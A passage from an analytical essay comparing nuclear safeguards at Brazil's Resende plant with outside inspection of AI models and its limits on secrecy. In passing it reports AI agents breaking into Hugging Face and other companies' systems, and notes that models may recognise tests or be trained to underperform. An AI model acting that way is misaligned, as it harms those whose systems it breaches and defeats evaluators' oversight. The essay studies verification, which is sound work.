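
A third kind of rule would forbid models with certain abilities, such as giving an untrained person substantial help in making a weapon of mass destruction. Checking this rule seems similar to inspecting Resende. Inspectors could question the model and judge its answers without learning how the developer trained it or copying the weights, much as IAEA inspectors sample a product cylinder without seeing the centrifuge.

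The first difficulty is knowing whether the model being tested is the one customers use. Scher and Thiergart suggest running tests inside protected hardware that can show the code and weights match those used in training or deployment. An earlier survey, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), focused on detecting unauthorised development and left checks on evaluations to later research.

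The larger difficulty is that a test shows only what a model did. Scher writes that nobody can currently put an upper limit on a model's abilities, and that models are getting better at recognising when they are being tested. A model might do badly because it lacks the ability, the examiner asked in the wrong way, or someone trained it to do badly. Inspectors at Resende had the same trouble judging the plant's capacity, but a laboratory could measure the enrichment of a sample.

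*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) makes the same contrast with an example from the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. The banned SS-20 and the permitted SS-25 looked identical from outside but carried different warheads, which a physical measurement could distinguish. Experts on both sides could check the measurement against an objective standard, but AI has no equivalent that experts generally accept.

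Better tests would also need more access. To find hidden abilities, examiners often train the model a little further, which changes its weights, so they need either the weights or a developer who will do the training under supervision. Anyone else who has the weights can also train it further. Harack and colleagues note that people can modify a large model with public weights on ordinary consumer hardware for thousands of dollars. A limit on ability would therefore have to cover what a model could do after cheap changes, as well as what it can do when tested.

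### A yes or no from inside the secret

When the evidence itself is secret, researchers want a machine to examine it and report only the result. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published the report by Harack and colleagues, describes the ideal as a scheme that proves compliance while protecting both sides' most important secrets.

Harack and colleagues propose to approach this ideal in steps. While the developer's chips are running, hardware in the data centre produces a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the code and data in use. The string doesn't reveal the code or data, but it will no longer match them if anyone changes them. Later the developer sends the code and data, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both sides built and guard together. Computers there check the material against the commitment and run the inspectors' tests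 on it. The developer can't prepare for the tests because it doesn't see them, and only the results leave the building.

The go/no-go neutron tests at Aramar followed a similar principle. The difference, again an inference from the Brazilian case, is that the instrument at Aramar stayed outside the panel, while the one in the neutral data centre has to hold the secret. The developer must therefore trust that it won't leak the secret, and the inspectors must trust that its results are accurate.

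Short answers limit what inspectors can learn, but they protect some secrets better than others. A pass-or-fail result carries one bit, and a model with a trillion two-byte weights contains 16 trillion bits, so an inspector could run a million tests without obtaining a useful part of it. A training method can be a much smaller secret, and twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions are enough to pick one possibility out of a million. For code, the two sides would have to agree on both the questions inspectors may ask and the length of the answers.

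Both sides would also have to trust the hardware. Some chips already offer confidential computing, which lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's. The UK government's AI Security Institute has tried it for safety tests with the AI company Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined. Baker and colleagues expect that capable attackers could break the present versions. Harack and colleagues add that nobody can check the whole structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. They see more promise in simple devices attached to the network outside the chips, which engineers could build with older technology, perhaps in only months of concentrated work.

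These schemes do not yet exist at the scale a treaty would need. Harack and colleagues judge that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computations today, but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues say cheats will probably be able to evade the technical methods until research has advanced a good deal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection of data centres as usable now, but cites a judgement that the most demanding level of AI audit, which includes short-notice visits and continuous monitoring for deception, is "not yet technically and organizationally feasible".

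Scher and Thiergart argue, probably rightly, that inspectors can often make up for missing technology with more access. Brazil, by contrast, could offer less access at Resende because inspectors already had good instruments. If AI inspections began before comparable instruments were ready, inspectors would have to see more of the secrets or accept that they could check fewer rules.

### Computation leaves nothing to weigh

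Even with good instruments, AI inspectors would have no equivalent of a uranium balance, which shows that material is missing long after it disappeared. A computation doesn't change the chips or leave particles on the walls. An inspector who arrives a week after a forbidden run may find only the model, if the developer has kept a copy there, so inspectors depend on records made at the time.

Harack and colleagues build on the fact that chips have a fixed capacity. If the total supply of compute is known, the more of it inspectors can account for, the less remains for anything forbidden. This is closer to the balance of separative work that inspectors calculate at some enrichment plants than to a balance of material. It is easier to apply to AI in one respect, because companies that sell chips advertise how fast they are, whereas the performance of Brazil's centrifuge was secret. But a developer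 that designs its own chips could have the same reason as Brazil to keep their performance secret.

A second difference is that someone can copy a model's weights and leave the original intact, whereas a thief who takes 75 kg of uranium-235 from a plant leaves it 75 kg short. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to prove that nobody has copied a set of data. Inspectors could count every chip in a data centre and confirm that the declared model was there, but they still would not know whether another copy was running somewhere else.

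A spy who saw the inside of Brazil's centrifuge would still have had to build one, which had taken the navy years, whereas a spy who copied a model's weights would have a working model straight away. Nobody can memorise two terabytes of weights, though, so a company can protect them by keeping inspectors' equipment away from them. But Scher points out that algorithmic secrets, such as ideas about training, are often small pieces of knowledge, and a visitor could memorise one. A company could therefore reasonably let inspectors walk among its chips while refusing to let a person read its code.

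Methods also change much faster in AI than in enrichment. The safeguards approach for Resende took about four years to settle, but the delay did little harm because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb did not change. If better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, a cap of 10²⁵ operations that took four years to negotiate would allow models as capable as those that needed 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations when the talks began.

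The part of the process that inspectors need to check may also change. According to Harack and colleagues, newer "reasoning" models do much more of their calculation when people use them, so a cap on training covers less of what makes them capable. Baker and colleagues doubt that any fixed limit on compute or ability could hold indefinitely. They think inspectors could instead monitor the most advanced models, giving governments time to prepare defences before the same abilities become cheap. Inspectors would then need to update their thresholds and methods regularly, and each update could reopen the question of what a company may keep covered.

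## How might governments and AI companies behave when asked to admit inspectors?

Brazil accepted inspections at Resende and then bargained over what the inspectors would see. Anthropic and OpenAI began to do much the same in September 2026, when both promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company and then spent weeks negotiating over trade secrets. Unlike Brazil, which was bargaining under a treaty, the companies could withdraw their promises. Governments have not yet been asked to admit AI inspectors, so forecasts of how they would respond depend more on Brazil's example.

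### Why Brazil settled

The Quadripartite Agreement had required Brazil to admit the IAEA since 1994. In the 2004 talks, Brazil's negotiators could refuse to uncover a centrifuge, but refusing safeguards altogether would have broken the treaty. If the talks had failed, the agency could have reported to its Board that it was unable to verify the plant.

American AI companies have made a much weaker commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page text calls for each company to have internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to receive the reports. The accord is not legally enforceable, though it leaves open turning its measures into law, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met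 Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*. It also sets up no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, so in practice each company chooses its own inspectors and negotiates what they see.

Brazil also bargained as a country in good standing. It had joined the NPT, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and two other arms control arrangements in the 1990s, and its officials saw no reason to become the test case for stricter rules on enrichment, according to Squassoni and Fite. In October 2004 the ambassador José Maurício Bustani wrote to *The Times* of London that it was "unacceptable" to compare Brazil with countries that had recently admitted secret nuclear work. Resentment made Brazil less willing to give way, and its record gave Washington a reason not to push hard.

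OpenAI came to its negotiations with a worse record. In July 2026 autonomous agents running on its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the break-in was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If a bad record forced companies to open up, OpenAI should have offered evaluators more than Anthropic did. It offered less. (Anthropic had disclosed that its own agents had hacked into other companies, so the two records may differ less than the lawsuit suggests.)

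An AI company could still complain of being singled out. Microsoft's chief executive attended the White House meeting but did not sign the accord. If governments inspected only the companies that had signed, those companies could fairly ask why their rivals were exempt. European centrifuge operators insisted on equal terms in 1983 for the same reason.

### An inspectorate both sides trust

Brazil agreed terms with ABACC before it settled with the IAEA, so it had a plan to defend and could say that a serious inspectorate found the plan adequate. The closest AI equivalents to ABACC are small research organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. AI companies have worked with these evaluators for years.

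ABACC was more independent than the AI companies' evaluators in two respects. A treaty created it, and half its governing Commission came from Argentina, Brazil's old rival. AI companies choose their own evaluators. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there was no settled system for funding evaluators and no standard for what they should see. In the same post, it announced that Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years.

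An AI version of ABACC, with rivals inspecting each other, would frighten the companies. They already worry that evaluators could carry secrets to competitors, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The measures under discussion in October 2026 included having company staff watch evaluators work and barring an evaluator from working at two companies at once. METR has nonetheless made arrangements with both Anthropic and OpenAI.

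According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that bank examiners have legal backing, so a bank can't end the arrangement because it dislikes an examiner's report.

### Military secrets and the moment of start-up

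The Resende centrifuges contained both the navy's secrets and the fuel company's, and Brazil publicly gave commercial secrecy as its reason for shielding them. AI companies also have two kinds of secret. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Both reasons can apply to the same document, and an outsider will find it hard to tell which one led the company to withhold it.

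Commercial and military reasons for secrecy would become harder to separate if armed forces relied on the same models as office workers. A government could then protect a company's data centre as a military site, and a company could cite its defence contracts to turn inspectors away. Both could do this without being dishonest, since military customers do have secrets worth keeping.

Timing also helped at Resende. Brazil had promised the Americans that it would agree terms with the IAEA before the plant started, and the arrival of uranium gave both sides a visible deadline. Workers began feeding in uranium hexafluoride for tests in February 2005, according to Squassoni and Fite, three months after the agreement in principle. The full safeguards approach followed only in March 2006. Brazil therefore waited for a partial agreement, but not the complete one, before it began enriching.

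The wait cost Brazil little, at most about $1 million a month if the finished plant would save $10 to 12 million a year on foreign enrichment. A month's delay to a leading AI model would probably cost its developer far more. A rule that tied a model's release to inspection would therefore give inspectors more leverage than the IAEA had, and companies would fight it for that reason.

Release is a poor deadline in any case. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that companies use models internally long before releasing them, and that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in because the trouble arose much earlier in development. The start of a large training run would be a closer equivalent to the first cylinder of uranium.

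### Who may see what

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised on 12 September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Both described giving evaluators access like an employee's.

Anthropic started in October by giving six people from METR company computers, office space and roughly the access that its own risk assessment staff have, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: METR; Apollo Research; Transluce, which studies how models behave; and Goodfire, which analyses their inner workings.

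| Evaluator | What it may examine | What the company holds back | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most internal systems | Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Most other information | Anthropic must approve |
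| METR at OpenAI | Records and saved versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Other training runs, in the first phase | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Whatever OpenAI withholds on technical, security or intellectual property grounds | OpenAI can request redactions, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
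| Transluce at OpenAI | Internal tests of whether models deceive or manipulate | Models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has not approved | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Not clearly defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings public |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding the outcomes its trainers want.)

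A model's architecture, meaning how its parts fit together, is the nearest thing in these arrangements to a covered centrifuge. Anthropic withholds it because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it will generally try to share it, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An evaluator can observe much of a model's behaviour without knowing its architecture. Anthropic has therefore done roughly what Brazil was asked to do, which was to open most of the site and cover one named item.

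OpenAI's limits are broader and harder to define. Apollo's team of six has four months, and Transluce has six weeks, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes a footnote in which OpenAI acknowledged that METR's work is narrower than METR had proposed in October. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports her saying that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees at all. OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for such work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

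Mowshowitz, a writer who follows the industry, welcomes the programme because it is voluntary, but concludes that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as carrying out the White House accord and did not mention the pledge. The accord is easier to satisfy, since it requires only that an outside evaluator exist.

### Foreign inspectors

Neither company's programme admits inspectors acting for a foreign government. The evaluators may employ foreigners, but they enter under contracts with the company, and the accord contains nothing about other countries. Britain's AI Security Institute has come closer, because it is a government body and has run tests with Anthropic, but it had no right to demand them.

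The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further. Under Article 91, the European Commission can demand documents from any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If the documents are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do it, and request access to the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An American developer could therefore have to open its model to an expert chosen by a foreign authority.

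Article 78 of the Act obliges the authorities to protect trade secrets, including source code, and to request only what is strictly necessary. The Quadripartite Agreement similarly obliges the IAEA to require only the minimum. Neither text specifies how much an inspector needs, so a dispute like the one at Resende could easily arise under the Act.

The Act would not settle the hardest cases. It excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its duties also depend on a company offering the model in Europe, so they would probably not cover a model that an American or Chinese developer used only at home. Safeguards, by contrast, applied to Brazil's uranium whether or not Brazil sold it.

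### Claims of secrecy in 2026

AI companies have already cited secrets to limit what outsiders see or publish:

- **August 2026.** METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, published their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report.
- **Early October 2026.** As recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. Anthropic said that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said that it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports.
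- **15 October 2026.** Anthropic announced that METR would not see its model architecture.
- **October 2026.** OpenAI had fired three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believed that the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.
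- **16 November 2026.** Apollo Research announced that OpenAI could withhold information to protect intellectual property or security.

Anthropic's refusal to show its architecture and OpenAI's right to withhold information from Apollo Research resemble Brazil's panels, because they keep things from the inspectors themselves. The August redactions and the early October talks concerned what evaluators could publish. That mattered less at Resende, because the IAEA does not publish its inspection findings for individual plants. It reports to a board of governments, so an inspector can know a secret without the public learning it. AI evaluators have no such board. If they can't publish something, nobody with power over the company may ever hear of it, apart from the company's own directors.

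Reuters' sources also said that the information a company regards as valuable intellectual property can be the same information that shows how risky its model is. Resende mostly avoided this problem, because the design of Brazil's bearing could not show whether uranium was missing. A company's method of training a model, however, may explain why the model deceives people, so redactions can remove evidence of danger even when the company's claim of secrecy is honest.

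Evaluators who depend on invitations may also hold back. METR and Redwood praised the access they eventually received, and said that OpenAI's feedback had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. But they acknowledged that the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report. IAEA inspectors have less reason to worry about being invited back, because the treaty guarantees their next visit.

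### What governments would probably ask for

A government asked to admit AI inspectors would probably first ask, as Brazil did in 2004, what inspections the other side accepted at home. Brazilian officials studied the American exemptions closely and seem to have wanted the same ones. If the United States proposed inspections abroad while keeping its own military AI projects closed, other countries would probably demand an equal exclusion. The exclusions could then cover the projects that worried everyone most.

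The Brazilian state owned both the Resende plant and the centrifuge technology it wanted to hide, so it decided both what to keep secret and which inspections to accept. In most countries, private companies own the advanced AI models, while the government signs the treaties. A government could therefore accept inspections over a company's objections, which was not an option for Brazil. It could also cite the company's trade secrets to avoid inspections that it disliked for its own reasons. Outsiders could not easily tell whether a government was protecting the company's secrets or using them as an excuse.

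### Two readings of Resende

The Resende case offers several reasons for hope. Brazil probably did have something to protect, and inspectors still found a way to verify the plant. Both sides have kept the bargain for two decades. The dispute was worst when the IAEA encountered panels that Brazil had already installed, which suggests that the parties should have agreed on the inspection plan while engineers were still designing the hall. The IAEA now encourages this approach, which it calls "safeguards by design". Whitlock (2025) explains in *Basic Principles of Safeguards by Design* that brackets, cable ducts and sealing points are cheap to include early in a design but expensive to add once a plant exists. At Japan's Rokkasho reprocessing plant, the IAEA and the operator began developing the inspection system in the late 1980s, alongside the building.

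For AI, this means deciding before a training run starts which records the company will keep, where evaluators will sit and which items will stay covered. The Hugging Face investigation shows what happens otherwise. METR and Redwood planned two days at OpenAI and needed six, spread over three visits. They received a more complete set of the agents' transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than people.

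Anthropic's conduct also supports the hopeful reading. It reportedly sought strict editorial control on 5 October, but ten days later it gave up any veto over METR's findings. However, an operator can plan early for inspectors only if it knows what they will require. Whitlock stresses that safeguards by design is voluntary and does not change a state's obligations. AI developers have few such obligations, so early talks could just as easily build a company's preferred limits into the site.

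The same events can be read more suspiciously. Outsiders could not test Brazil's claim to have a secret without seeing the centrifuges, but the IAEA gave up its demand for full visual access. Brazil had already cited the panels at Aramar to justify those at Resende, so one concession supported the next, and it has since refused the Additional Protocol for more than twenty years. On this reading, any owner has a strong incentive to claim a secret, even if it has none.

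Let B be what an owner gains by falsely claiming secrecy to hide an embarrassing fact, *p* the chance that someone exposes the claim as false, and F the penalty if that happens. The owner has an incentive to make the false claim whenever B is greater than *p* × F. At Resende *p* was close to zero, so the size of the penalty hardly mattered. If a neutral reviewer examined one claim in five and always recognised a false one, the penalty would have to be more than five times the gain to deter false claims.

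AI evaluators can partly supply that check. METR sees the text that Anthropic wants to redact, and it can say publicly that a redaction is excessive without revealing the contents. Apollo Research can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, it can also report that OpenAI declined to confirm something an employee said. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the group's right to describe the limits of its own work an essential part of the arrangement. Courts go further, since a judge can read disputed documents in private, and California's lawsuit may subject some of OpenAI's claims to that kind of review.

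None of this helps with material the evaluators never see. METR cannot say whether Anthropic's architecture contains anything relevant to risk, and Transluce cannot know what an unapproved researcher would have told it. The suspicious reading is therefore stronger where a company limits access than where it only edits a report. OpenAI relies more on limiting access than Anthropic does.

The suspicious reading also gets part of the history wrong. Brazil was already refusing the Additional Protocol in 2003, before the IAEA conceded anything at Resende, so the settlement did not cause the refusal. If the IAEA had been firmer about the centrifuges, it might have delayed the plant without changing Brazil's mind about the protocol. But the promises of 2026 fit the suspicious reading better than the hopeful one in one important respect. Brazil was bound by an agreement, so its bargaining could only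 reduce what inspectors were allowed to do, whereas an AI company that bargains too hard can end up with no inspectors without breaking any rule.

### How far one case can go

Brazil had a treaty, a good record, a friendly inspectorate and a plant it wanted to open. The Resende case can't show which of these conditions produced the settlement, because they were all present at once and there is no otherwise identical case that lacked one. The case also became famous because it went badly. Brazil had already agreed to safeguards at dozens of other facilities, and if most of those talks were uneventful, a reader who knows only Resende will expect too much conflict.

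The evidence from AI covers several companies and evaluators, but it is only months old, and the two companies that have gone furthest are both American and volunteered. A company that agrees to inspections in the weeks after a scandal may behave differently once the attention has passed, and a government that never volunteered may behave differently from those two companies.
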